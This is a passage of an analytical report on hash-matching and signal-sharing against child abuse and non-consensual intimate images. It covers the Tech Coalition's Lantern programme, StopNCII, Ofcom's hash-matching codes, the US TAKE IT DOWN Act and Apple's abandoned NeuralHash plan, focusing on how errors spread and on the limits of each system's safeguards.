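The users in the previous section lost accounts at one company, sometimes across several of its services. Lantern lets separate companies act on the same suspicion. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against online child sexual exploitation, launched it in 2023. Participants share email addresses, usernames and other details of accounts they have linked to abuse, as well as hashes, web addresses and keywords.

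Hash matching can miss offenders who move between sites, which Meta (2023) gives as the reason for Lantern. Account details can expose some of these offenders. For example, an adult who befriends a child in a game and then moves the conversation to a private messaging app may never send an image that is in a hash database. A username or email address may be the only link between the adult's two accounts.

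A company can check a hash match by looking at the file. If an email address matches, the company can find the customer, but the evidence against that customer is still on the platform that shared the address. Usernames are even less reliable, because different people can use the same name on different sites. A person whose email address is wrongly listed can lose accounts at many companies, whereas a wrongly listed picture may lead to the removal of one post from each of many people.

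Before Lantern's launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned an assessment from BSR, a sustainable-business organisation. The *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) lists names, dates of birth, gender and contact details among the information that signals may contain. Companies may not share passport or social security numbers, employment or education details, or sensitive personal characteristics.

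### What the figures count

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* give these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled at the end of the year | 26 | 31 |
| Of these: financial institutions | 3 | 3 |
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Of these: web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Of these: hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 |
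| Of these: account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Of these: keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 |
| Accounts acted on | 102,082 | at least 31,504 |
| Companies whose results are included | 10 | 26 |

The programme has kept growing. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* counts 35 participants, including OpenAI. MediaPost's *TikTok Joins Child-Harm Protection Platform Lantern* (2026) reports that TikTok's American joint venture joined in September 2026.

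The number of signals more than tripled in 2025, but account information fell by 87% and made up less than 1% of the total. The Tech Coalition doesn't explain the fall, but its advice in 2024 to prefer small, high-quality uploads may have contributed. It wants to reverse the fall by encouraging companies to share several details about each offender.

Companies acted on more than four accounts for every piece of account information shared in 2025. They may have found some through older signals, and others because a listed file or web address led them to the account that had posted it. The Tech Coalition doesn't break the number down, so outsiders can't tell how many people lost an account because another company had named them.

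The total for accounts is a minimum. Companies don't have to report their results, some are still working out how to track them, and the count leaves out accounts that the company sharing the signal had already closed. Another page of the report gives the total as 31,485 instead of 31,504, with no explanation. The fall from 102,082 isn't good evidence that Lantern became less useful, because the set of reporting companies and their methods changed.

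These figures don't measure how many actions were wrong, or identify accounts that were closed and then restored after an appeal. The closest thing to a success rate comes from a 2024 trial in which one platform sent another the usernames of people it had confirmed as offenders. The second platform investigated and took action on 73.5% of them. The Tech Coalition doesn't say what happened with the rest. The second platform may have found no such account, no violation, or a different person with the same username.

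### One investigation at three companies

The Tech Coalition describes a case that began when police contacted Meta about a man who was sharing original abuse material of a child. Meta's investigators found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services. The people involved seemed to form a network, and two of them, a mother and a babysitter, said they had sexually abused children.

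Meta sent NCMEC a report and passed signals to other companies through Lantern. Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts that it linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. It closed the accounts, banned the users and reported them to the authorities. Microsoft took action against several Xbox accounts. Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to multiple arrests.

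Block would probably not have recognised the payments without Meta's signals, since a transfer for abuse material can look like any other. The case is therefore good evidence that sharing signals helps. It is weaker evidence that Block identified the right accounts, because the report doesn't say how Block connected the 18 accounts or how many of their owners police arrested. Someone who had paid the babysitter only for babysitting could have appeared in the same payment records.

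In another case, signals from the streaming service Twitch led Meta to a man who appeared to be coercing boys into making abuse material. He seemed to be head coach at a children's football academy in Britain, and he posed as a teenage girl on Instagram. Police arrested him.

### A mistaken signal on the same route

Suppose platform A makes the mistake Google made with the father in San Francisco, whose photographs were for a doctor. A closes a user's account and shares his email address through Lantern, tagged as belonging to a producer of abuse material. Platform B finds an account with the same address and has to decide whether its owner has broken B's own rules. The account contains pictures of a toddler on a beach. An investigator who came across them by chance would probably see nothing wrong, but one who has just read the tag may find them suspicious.

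Independent reviews limit the damage without preventing it. Suppose the address matches accounts at five companies, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming the accusation. If the reviewers err independently, the chance that the father loses at least one more account is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

while the chance that he loses all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five reviewers rely on the same misleading tag and reach the same conclusion, he has an 80% chance of keeping every account and a 20% chance of losing them all. He loses one account on average either way, but losing five at once is much worse, and it is far more likely when the reviews are not independent.

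A payment service would have even less context, because it would see only transactions, such as regular transfers to a babysitter, and no family photographs. If the transactions looked suspicious, the service could close the account and file a Suspicious Activity Report, which American financial institutions use to alert the government to possible crimes. US law forbids the institution from telling the customer about the report.

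Platform B could also appear to confirm platform A's mistake. In a case from Brazil, the file-storage company MEGA followed up a signal from Meta, found more accounts and shared new signals in return. In another case, signals from Meta matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already closed. The Tech Coalition says this reinforced confidence in those earlier decisions. That confidence is justified if each company had its own evidence. But if B had closed the father's account mainly because of A's signal, and then shared a signal of its own, A could mistake B's signal for independent evidence.

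If the father wins his appeal at A, A should delete its signal. Neither transparency report describes a duty for B or the payment service to reopen the case. As BSR points out, he would have to appeal to each company separately. Alarms based on the number of successful appeals wouldn't help him either. The Colombian police cartoon led to 210 successful appeals against one entry, but a wrongly listed person can usually win only one at each company.

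### Payment services

The Tech Coalition began testing Lantern with financial institutions in August 2024. Block and Western Union took part first, and PayPal joined after other members noticed more PayPal accounts in sextortion schemes, in which offenders threaten to publish a child's intimate pictures unless the child sends money or more pictures.

The trial had stricter rules than the main programme. According to the Tech Coalition, technology companies chose whether to take part and could share a signal only if they had confirmed a financial element, such as a payment linked to the abuse. Financial institutions used a separate database and could not see Lantern's other signals. They also could not add signals, so a payment service's mistake would not spread through Lantern to other participants. Under these rules, the father's email address should not have reached a payment service unless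 A had also mistaken one of his payments for part of the abuse.

The Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern* records 1,935 signals and 108 investigations, some of which led to reports to the US government. It does not give the number of investigations that cleared a customer. Signals worked best when they included the date and amount of a confirmed payment, but the institutions often lacked enough context. More context would help them distinguish innocent customers from offenders, but it would also require sharing more private information about both.

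This distinction matters especially in sextortion cases, because the victim is often the person who sends the money. A payment service that traces every transfer to an extortionist's account will find teenage victims, and perhaps parents who paid for them. Their transfers may look like purchases of abuse material from the same person. An investigator who has only the recipient's account number might ban these customers, but could protect them if the signal specified the crime.

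BSR reviewed the extension after the trial. According to the Tech Coalition's summary, the review treated access to financial services as a right on which other rights depend, including property rights and participation in economic life. BSR also examined how financial institutions monitor transactions and file suspicious activity reports. The Tech Coalition made the extension permanent in 2025, at first for American institutions, and has since opened it to institutions in any country (*Lantern expands to financial institutions worldwide*). These institutions can still only receive signals, and services for payments between individuals have priority.

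### How far the safeguards reach

Lantern does not close accounts. Participants must review each signal and may act only if they find a violation of their own policies. The rule is sensible, but companies' internal practices are harder to control. In 2023 BSR wrote that most participants checked signals manually, but that others might act on them automatically. It also warned that some might punish users for conduct on another platform, which a company's own policies may allow. Since 2024 applicants have had to confirm that they employ enough people to review signals and investigate cases.

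A company must also review a signal manually before sharing it. That review doesn't always cover the material itself. Most web addresses shared in 2024 carried only a general CSAM tag. The Tech Coalition suggests that companies may have found these links in advertisements or discussions and uploaded them without opening them.

Every signal needs at least one tag from a common list. One tag marks abuse images that people share to express outrage, which can prevent these users from being mistaken for people who trade such images. Other tags depend heavily on judgement. Early grooming, for example, can include excessive compliments, personal questions and encouragement to keep a conversation secret. About a third of the account information shared in 2025 carried a grooming tag. BSR considered mistakes more likely for grooming than for abuse images, because the definition of grooming is less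 clear and political opponents have used the word against gay and transgender people. Companies can also add the number of the report they sent to NCMEC, which should help investigators recognise when reports from two companies stem from the same discovery.

Participants also complete annual training and a compliance review. In 2025, 30 of the 31 companies passed, and the other had joined too late in December to take part. In 2024, one of 26 failed and had to leave, so the requirement is enforced to some extent. But that year's process consisted of training, a company survey and a data protection assessment. A survey can show that a company has a rule about manual review, but not how long its staff spend on each case or how often they disagree with a signal.

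When Lantern launched, companies could share no information about users under 18 except hashes of abuse images. BSR supported this restriction unless evidence showed that such information was necessary. In 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for cases where the main offender is a minor. Companies must take extra care to verify the basis and need for sharing, add a special tag, and send the signal only to the company directly concerned.

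The Brazilian case shows why companies wanted this. The suspect was a 13-year-old girl who appeared to have distributed abuse material and may have abused her infant sibling. Police intervened during a live call and protected the baby. They acted on Meta's report to the authorities rather than on Lantern, but Lantern's signals helped Discord ban a related user and MEGA disable a link and close four accounts. But the Tech Coalition doesn't say how many minors companies have reported to each other, or how many of those signals proved wrong.

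Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. Participants removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information. A company normally removes a signal because it no longer meets the criteria or its permitted storage period has ended. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each removed signal, so it can't say how many of the 453 were mistakes. Deleting the details protects people who should never have been listed. If the Tech Coalition also kept a short code for the reason for removal, without the person's details, it could publish the number of mistakes and still protect these people.

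Participants also promise to refuse contributions from governments and to disclose any official request for access within 14 days. In the Cash App case, however, a police request prompted the investigation that produced Meta's signals. Meta did its own investigation, and there is no sign that the request was improper. But a government could use the same route to get someone's details onto the list without contributing anything directly.

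### What became of BSR's advice

BSR made 19 recommendations in 2023. The Tech Coalition replied that it had already implemented nine and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. Its later publications show the outcomes of some of these recommendations.

| BSR's recommendation | What the Tech Coalition has reported |
|---|---|
| Train participants and enforce their commitments | Annual training and compliance reviews; one company left |
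| Adopt a policy on government requests | Policy introduced in 2024, when three companies reported requests concerning Lantern; no figure for 2025 |
| Show certain signals only to the companies they concern | Optional since 2024; required for minors who are the main offenders |
| Consider other industries, perhaps through a trial | Financial institutions admitted |
| Publish the number of unsubstantiated signals and wrongful account removals | Neither figure appears in the 2025 report |
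| Investigate outside audits and access for researchers | A promise in 2023 to explore both; researchers still cannot join |
| Prevent users from downloading all signals at once | Not mentioned in the 2025 report |

The Tech Coalition has mostly worked on controlling who may join and what members promise to do. The missing measures would let outsiders check the results. BSR's recommendation on audits gives little help, because the text under it discusses how viewers report content on Twitch and seems to have come from another assessment by mistake.

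In 2025 BSR also reviewed signals about AI-generated abuse material. It expected such material to increase the number of cases, require companies to share more details with police, and involve more offenders who are minors. Companies shared 5,641 AI-related signals that year, up from 327 in 2024. All were web addresses, most commonly of services that use AI to undress people in photographs.

According to the Tech Coalition, BSR again recommended clear definitions, careful admission of new participants and strict enforcement of existing rules for both the AI signals and the financial extension. BSR also wanted applicants to show that they could handle appeals and government requests properly. The new procedure for young offenders deals with one of the risks BSR identified. The Tech Coalition doesn't say in its summary which other changes followed from these two reviews.

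### Whether people can keep reviewing

Lantern runs on ThreatExchange, a system that Meta built for sharing information about threats. In 2025, 22 participants used it through a screen interface, where staff can look up signals manually. Five used an API, which connects Lantern directly to a company's software, and four had not finished setting up access. The year before, only two had fully adopted the API. The Tech Coalition wants more companies to use the API because it makes uploading signals, matching them and reporting results easier.

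Human review seems manageable at the current volume. The 26 companies that reported results took about 77,000 actions in 2025 against accounts, web addresses and pieces of content, or roughly 12 per company each working day. The number varies widely between companies, and it excludes matches that staff reviewed and dismissed.

The API could change this, because software can compare every new signal with every account on a platform. If a company matched all 6,941 pieces of account information shared in 2025 and spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take about 3,500 hours, or a year's work for two full-time employees. At the 2024 volume, it would need 15 or 16 employees. A large company could afford that. A small one would have to be selective, spend less time on each case or let software decide.

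Hashes and web addresses made up 96% of the signals shared through Lantern in 2025, and one listed video can match thousands of uploads. Nobody will look at every copy, and nobody should have to once several people have confirmed that the video shows the abuse of a child. A workable rule would let software block the file or link but have a person decide whether to close the account behind it. Lantern's published rules instead require participants to review signals of every type.

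Greater use of the API could also make mistakes easier to correct. The Tech Coalition plans to collect results throughout 2026 in standard data fields instead of relying on an annual survey. It could include fields for "no violation found" and "reversed on appeal", which would provide the error figures BSR asked for. When a company withdrew a signal, the system could automatically alert every participant that had acted on it, so they could reopen their cases. Lantern would then have to record which companies had used each signal and keep that record until they had all reconsidered their decisions.

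## Intimate-image hashes and Britain's hash-matching rules

SWGfL, a British online safety charity, runs StopNCII (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images) for adults who fear that somebody will publish, or has already published, an intimate picture of them without their consent. Companies in Lantern must review a signal before they share it, but nobody at SWGfL or the companies participating in StopNCII sees the picture before its hash goes on the list.

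### Hashing a picture on the victim's phone

The user selects pictures or videos on a phone or computer, and the device computes their hashes. It sends only the hashes, according to *How StopNCII.org Works*. StopNCII.org accepts AI-generated fakes as well as real photographs. Participating platforms search for matches and remove those that break their own rules on intimate images. Platforms that join later also receive the existing hashes.

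SWGfL argues that the design removes a major barrier to seeking help, because victims don't have to upload the picture to another company. A woman whose former partner is threatening to publish a nude photograph has good reason not to send it to strangers, and a central store of such pictures would attract hackers and blackmailers. She can also list the picture before anyone has posted it, whereas GIFCT's members usually list files they have already found on their services.

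SWGfL's chief executive, quoted by Ofcom (2026), cites research suggesting that over 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year.

### What a hostile user could submit

StopNCII never receives the picture, so it can't check what the picture shows or who is in it. A politician's aide could hash an embarrassing press photograph, or a former partner could hash an adult performer's advertisements, and StopNCII couldn't tell those hashes from legitimate ones. An auditor also couldn't check the list the way Concentrix checked NCMEC's, because there are no files to look at.

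The main protection against mistaken entries is the platforms' own review. An entry does no harm until somebody posts a matching picture, which a moderator can then look at. A moderator who sees a politician at a lectern will know at once that the picture isn't intimate. Review protects the performer less, because her picture does show nudity and a moderator can't tell from it whether she agreed to its publication.

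StopNCII also limits each request to 20 photos or videos, but tells users with more files to submit several cases (*Create Your Case*). Someone who wanted to list 1,000 pictures would need 50 requests. StopNCII doesn't store users' email addresses, so it would have little evidence that one person had sent all 50. Identity checks would help, but they would also put off some of the victims the service exists to protect.

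No well-documented case of anyone using StopNCII to suppress an innocent picture has come to light, but this is only mildly reassuring. The public never hears about a bad entry if a moderator recognises it and leaves the post up. When a moderator wrongly removes a picture, the person who posted it may learn only that it broke a rule, and can't look up the entry because StopNCII shows a case only to someone with its case number and password.

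### From a voluntary list to a legal duty

Until 2025, companies in Britain could choose whether to match uploads against lists like these. The Online Safety Act 2023 now requires them to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom, the regulator, describes suitable steps in codes of practice.

The hash-matching rules are formally recommendations, but a company that doesn't use hash matching where a code recommends it must prove that it achieves the same result by other means. Ofcom can fine companies that fail in their duties up to 10% of their global annual revenue.

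Ofcom's first code on illegal content, which was finalised in December 2024 and took effect in March 2025, recommended matching images and web addresses against lists of known CSAM. The image-matching recommendation applies to large services with at least a medium risk of such material, high-risk services with over 700,000 monthly UK users, and high-risk file-sharing services of any size. Under the code, the hashes should come from specialists in identifying CSAM, so bodies such as the IWF do the vetting. The provisions on accuracy and human review are similar to those for intimate images, described below. Ofcom reports that some file-sharing services have introduced perceptual hash matching in response to its enforcement action.

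In *Pushing platforms to go further* (June 2025), Ofcom proposed extending automated detection, including perceptual hash matching for terrorist images and videos, and for intimate images. It finalised the intimate-image measure first. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom cites the severe effects on victims and the growth in abuse caused by generative AI. It says some services already use hash matching and that the evidence suggests it works.

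Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, presented most of the other measures to Parliament in November. They now stand as follows:

| Material | Recommended method | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known CSAM | Hash matching | In force since March 2025; extension to more pornography services before Parliament |
| Known intimate images | Hash matching | In force since September 30, 2026 |
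| Known terrorist content | Hash matching | Before Parliament |
| CSAM that nobody has identified before | Detection technology such as classifiers | Before Parliament |

Murray (2026) explains in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that either House of Parliament has 40 days to object, and that the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. Breaks of more than four days don't count towards the 40, so the Christmas recess will push the start date further into 2027.

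### Verified and unverified hashes

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) contains the most detailed attempt to deal with an unchecked list. Its intimate-image measure covers the same kinds of service as the CSAM measure, plus high-risk pornography services of any size. It applies only to content that users share publicly, so it doesn't involve scanning private messages. Digital Watch's *UK proposes hash-matching rules to combat intimate image abuse in search results* describes a parallel measure for large general search engines.

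Companies should use a list with hashes of a significant number of original items, update it regularly and protect it from interference. Ofcom says it wants them to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. They should use perceptual hashing where they can. For videos, they may use cryptographic hashes if their list supports nothing better, although these usually miss recompressed copies.

The code calls a hash "verified" if someone had determined that the content was intimate image abuse by the time the hash was added to the database. StopNCII can't make that determination, so its hashes are unverified. The first time an unverified hash matches something on a service, the company must review the content before treating it as illegal. If the company uses perceptual hashing and later changes the hashing settings, the next match counts as a first match again. For other matches, the company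 may remove the content automatically if it has enough confidence in its system.

This rule should catch the photograph of the politician at the lectern, but it has a gap when the first match is false. Suppose a hash belongs to an intimate picture but first matches a harmless beach photograph, which the moderator leaves up. Because the next match isn't the first, the code no longer requires a review, even though nobody has yet seen the picture behind the hash. A sensible company would keep reviewing matches until it found a close copy of the listed picture.

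Verified hashes carry a different risk. When a company discovers intimate image abuse that isn't on its lists, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash added. If its moderator misjudged the picture, the hash can still count as verified, because somebody determined that the picture was abuse. The definition of "verified" doesn't say how many people must look at the picture or what they must know about consent. Other companies can then skip the special review at first match, so a moderator's mistake could spread further than a malicious submission to StopNCII.

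### Accuracy and human review

The code asks companies to balance precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, against recall, the share of listed material that the system finds. Suppose a service receives ten million uploads, including 1,000 copies of listed pictures:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Copies found | 850 | 950 |
| Harmless pictures flagged | 10 | 1,000 |
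| Precision | 850 / 860 ≈ 99% | 950 / 1,950 ≈ 49% |
| Recall | 85% | 95% |

The loose threshold finds 100 more copies but also wrongly matches 990 more harmless pictures. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on what is done with the matches. Moderators who check all 1,950 can leave the harmless pictures up, but if software deletes every match, about half the deletions are wrong.

Ofcom sets no minimum for either measure. A company should consider how much intimate image abuse its service is likely to contain, what proportion of its matches are false positives, and how well it identifies those false positives. It should record how it struck the balance and review the system's performance at least every six months. The proportion of false positives is useful to require because it reflects the mix of content on the service.

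Human moderators must review an "appropriate proportion" of the detected content. In its *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse hash matching*, Ofcom expects more human review when a company favours recall or uses unverified hashes, because both increase the risk of false positives. It makes an exception where the company uses other technology to verify the content, which could presumably be an AI model that detects nudity. Such a model would catch the error in the politician's case, but it would be no better than a moderator at determining whether the performer had consented.

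### Correcting the list

Companies must also take reasonable steps to remove a wrong hash from any database they use. This goes further than GIFCT's feedback function, which members can ignore. The code distinguishes a wrong entry from a false match. If a harmless picture matches a cryptographic hash, the company can conclude that the entry is wrong, because the two files are identical. If the match is perceptual, the company can conclude this from the picture only when it reasonably believes that the two hashes match exactly. Otherwise the entry may be correct and the match false, in which case deleting the hash would leave a victim unprotected.

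The rule works less well when the same picture is legal in one post and illegal in another. An adult performer might sell a photograph to subscribers and list its hash with StopNCII to stop other people from leaking it. If she posts the photograph herself, a moderator may rightly decide that the post isn't abuse. Read literally, the code would then allow the company to treat the hash as wrong and ask for its removal, even though she still needs it to stop leaks. StopNCII would have to recognise that the company's decision applied only to that post.

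Users can appeal to the platform if they think it has wrongly removed their content. The code lists appeals among its safeguards for free expression and privacy. Under the code, companies should also consider how a wrong decision would affect the user when they set the amount of human review. A successful appeal may give the company grounds to seek the hash's removal. But the measure does not require anyone to alert other companies that have acted on the same hash, so their users would still have to appeal separately.

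### Terrorist content and new abuse images

Context is a harder problem when hash matching is used for terrorist content. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the government department responsible for online safety, presents matching as a way to remove content without anyone having to see it first. This benefits moderators who would otherwise have to view images of child abuse, but it also means that nobody checks whether a post that matches propaganda is a news report.

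A new duty to use hash matching will probably also increase demand for lists such as GIFCT's. Companies would then have a legal reason to rely on a list even though nobody has published its error rate and people disagree about what counts as terrorism.

Detecting previously unseen CSAM is the larger technical step, because it requires classifiers or similar tools. According to Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom online safety bulletin December 2025* (2025), Ofcom said companies should adopt automated tools, provided these are "accurate and effective". Ofcom went ahead with the measure in November 2026. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists a separate new code for technology that detects unknown content.

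Whether a tool meets Ofcom's condition depends on how common abuse images are on the service where it is used. To find out, a company would need to test the tool on its own traffic and have people check a sample of what it flags.

Mistakes would also harm users more under the November package. Murray says companies should ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content. A company that repeated Google's mistake about the two fathers could then say it had followed the code.

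Murray describes another, milder measure as protecting children from suspected illegal content in their recommendations while the company assesses it. The post stays online during the assessment, so a false alarm does less damage. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using detection technology against more kinds of harm.

### Too vague, too broad or too weak

Graham Smith, a British internet lawyer, objects to the way Ofcom frames some of these duties. A June 2025 proposal would have certain relatively large platforms look for suitable technology to detect fraud and some other offences, and introduce it if it met Ofcom's criteria. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*, points out that Ofcom described an evaluation process but set no concrete parameters for the technology. He argues that duties to detect and remove content interfere with free expression, so human rights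 law requires them to be clear and certain. He also contrasts them with the EU's Digital Services Act, which forbids governments from imposing general monitoring obligations on platforms.

Ofcom's preference for principles has an advantage, since one threshold would not suit every service. But Smith's objection also partly applies to the intimate-image code. A company could probably defend either threshold in the example above if it recorded its reasons, and users could not tell which it had chosen.

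Cautious companies will also tend to remove too much because the risks are uneven. A company that lets listed images spread risks a large fine and bad publicity. It has duties to protect free expression too, but a regulator is much less likely to notice if the company removes a thousand harmless pictures.

Small services worry about the burden. Baker (2026), of the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, wrote after the November announcement that the terrorism measure applies to all file-sharing platforms. He expects many small ones to block British users, comply, or ignore Ofcom's fines and wait for it to seek a court order blocking them. In its press release, the government describes the measure even more broadly, as covering "all other platforms". In the intimate-image code, Ofcom responds to such concerns by tying the measure to risk and, for many services, to size. This helps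 a small low-risk forum, but not a small file-sharing service that Ofcom considers high-risk.

Companies may also use "demonstrably equivalent tools" instead of perceptual hash matching, according to a ministerial statement from June 2026 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). A small company might find it harder to show that another tool is equivalent than to install the matching software.

Some survivors of intimate image abuse think the rules demand too little. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, one woman says that sites and their moderators should be responsible, and that women shouldn't have to search the internet for pictures of themselves. Ofcom replied that victims will need to report an image only once, through a service such as StopNCII. But a single report works only at companies that use the service's hash list and only for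 copies close enough to match, and victims can't report pictures they don't know exist.

Smith (2026) observes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that nobody is happy with the Act. Supporters complain that Ofcom is slow and timid, while critics complain of over-removal and chilling effects on small, low-risk forums. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it has to consult, gather evidence and take account of human rights law, but wants to work faster.

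Ofcom has begun to enforce the intimate-image measure. It has opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it decided not to name, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*.

### The American 48-hour rule

Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal starts with a complaint to the platform instead of a match against a shared list. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, along with known identical copies (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, enforces the rule, which also covers images made or altered with AI (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

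According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by a law firm, a valid request must contain:

- the signature of the person in the image or an authorised representative
- enough information to find the image
- a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual
- contact details

This gives a platform more information than a StopNCII hash alone, because the platform can see the picture at once and write to the sender. But a notice with a false name and a false statement can appear to meet all four requirements, and the platform has only two days to discover that it is false. The Act doesn't create a procedure for the person who posted the picture to object.

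The duty to remove copies is narrower than Britain's in that it covers only known identical copies, while Ofcom recommends perceptual hashes, which also find edited ones. Platforms must make reasonable efforts to find these copies, but Orrick considers it uncertain what that involves.

There is little evidence yet of how often people have used the Act dishonestly. Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act’s notice and removal requirements enter into effect* reports that the FTC has sent warning letters and opened a website where people can report platforms that don't comply. Those complaints will reveal images that stayed up when they should have come down, but not lawful pictures removed after a false request. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject, so outsiders can't work out an error rate.

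False requests could also affect more than one platform. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* says the FTC encourages companies to hash removed images and, where appropriate, share the hashes with StopNCII or a similar service run by NCMEC. If an American platform accepted a false request under time pressure and shared the hash, British services could receive it through StopNCII. They would have to review the first match if the hash was marked as unverified, but could remove the picture without looking at it if the hash was marked as verified.

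## Apple's abandoned plan to match photos on phones

StopNCII computes hashes on a victim's phone so that the picture never has to leave it. In August 2021 Apple announced that its customers' phones would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, against a hidden list of known child abuse images. Apple postponed the plan a month later, cancelled it in December 2022 and never put the system into use. The design still matters because Apple described its safeguards in more technical detail than the organisations behind most working lists have described theirs.

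Apple (2021) said in a security review that the system was meant to find collections of known abuse images and reveal nothing about other photos. A phone with iCloud Photos switched off would not hash any pictures.

### From photograph to hash

PDQ applies a fixed formula to every picture, whereas Apple's algorithm, NeuralHash, relied on a neural network. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, studied a copy of the network that they had extracted from a Mac. It works in four steps:

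1. The device resizes the photograph to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. The network, which has 1.8 million adjustable parameters, turns it into 128 numbers that describe its visual features.
3. The device multiplies these numbers by a fixed table, which produces 96 new numbers.
4. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0, giving a hash of 96 bits.

Engineers train such a network by showing it two versions of one photograph, such as the original and a cropped copy, along with a photograph of something else. They adjust the network until the two versions get similar numbers and the other photograph gets different ones. This training requires no abuse images, and Apple said it had used none. NeuralHash could therefore recognise only copies of listed pictures, so it would almost certainly not have flagged the two fathers whom Google reported.

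### Who could put an entry on the list

Apple could not check the entries itself because, it wrote, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess abuse images. A child safety organisation might submit a harmless picture by mistake or because somebody forced it to. Apple therefore planned to list only hashes that at least two organisations, in countries with different governments, had submitted independently. It had originally named only NCMEC as a source and adopted the new rule after widespread criticism, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*.

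Under this rule, a government that wanted to find copies of a protest photograph would need help from an organisation in another country. GIFCT's database, by comparison, accepts an entry from a single member. The rule protects less against honest mistakes if the organisations copy hashes from each other. NCMEC, the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection already pool hashes, so two organisations could hold the same wrong hash when only one had looked at the picture. Apple would also have missed every image known to just one organisation, probably including many of the newest.

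Every iPhone would receive the same encrypted list as part of the operating system. For each version, Apple would publish a root hash, a short value computed from the whole list that changes if anybody alters an entry. Customers could compare it with the value on their own phones. An auditor could visit Apple and confirm that the list contained only the overlap between the organisations' submissions, without seeing any pictures or raw hashes. That would rule out additions by Apple's staff, but only the child safety organisations could check whether the picture behind an entry was illegal.

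Building the list into the operating system would have made it hard to tamper with but slow to correct. Apple ruled out updating the list separately, so a mistaken entry would presumably have stayed on each phone until the owner installed a new version of the system.

In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk object that nothing in the system ensured that every phone received the same list, and that Apple never specified the details of the audit. They and Apple probably disagree about what counts as assurance. A customer could discover a different list only if the phone displayed the true root hash, and Apple relied on security researchers inspecting its code to check that it did. Canetti and colleagues want guarantees that hold even if somebody has tampered with the software.

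### From a match to an accusation

The phone would compare each photograph with the encrypted list but could not read the result. It would then attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the upload, containing the result and a small copy of the picture. Apple's servers could open an account's matching vouchers only once the account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. Below the threshold, Apple could not count the matches, because phones would mix in decoy vouchers.

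Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the small copies against the list again with a different perceptual hash. Apple's staff would look at the pictures that matched both times. If they saw child abuse, they would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

The reviewers would not have the listed pictures for comparison, so they would judge only whether the customer's pictures showed abuse. This would protect strongly against most mistaken entries. If somebody had listed a political poster, the reviewers would see a poster, leave the account open and refer the matter to Apple's engineers. They would be less likely to catch a picture of a young-looking adult whom two organisations had already mistaken for a child.

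Canetti and colleagues found a gap in the threshold that, as far as they know, nobody had discussed publicly in the years since the announcement. To save space, Apple encrypts a photograph with a key derived from the file itself, so it can tell when two customers store identical files. Once one customer had passed the threshold and Apple could read the matching pictures, it could have found everyone else with exactly the same file, including people with a single match. Canetti and colleagues say US law would then seem to require Apple to report what it had found, though they stress that they are not lawyers. Someone whose phone had backed up one such picture, received unasked in a group chat, could have been reported to NCMEC.

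### Thirty matches and one error in a trillion

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. In a test, it had compared 100 million photographs that were not abuse material with hashes from NCMEC and found three false matches. For its calculations Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times as high. (Apple called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, which is a little generous.)

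Suppose that a customer has N photographs, that each has a probability p of a false match, and that the matches are independent. The expected number of false matches is λ = Np, and the chance of at least T of them is approximately

1 − exp(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵀ⁻¹/(T − 1)!].

For a library of 100,000 photographs and Apple's cautious rate, λ is 0.1. The results are:

| Matches needed | Chance of wrongly flagging the account | Accounts wrongly flagged out of 100 million |
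|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5 million |
| 2 | 0.47% | 468,000 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 15,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million | 8 |
| 8 | 1 in 4.4 trillion | practically none |
| 30 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶³ | practically none |

A threshold of eight matches would have been enough for this library. Apple chose 30 because it also assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one. By the same formula, a threshold of 30 keeps the risk below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photographs. The drawback of the higher threshold is that somebody with 20 known abuse images would go undetected.

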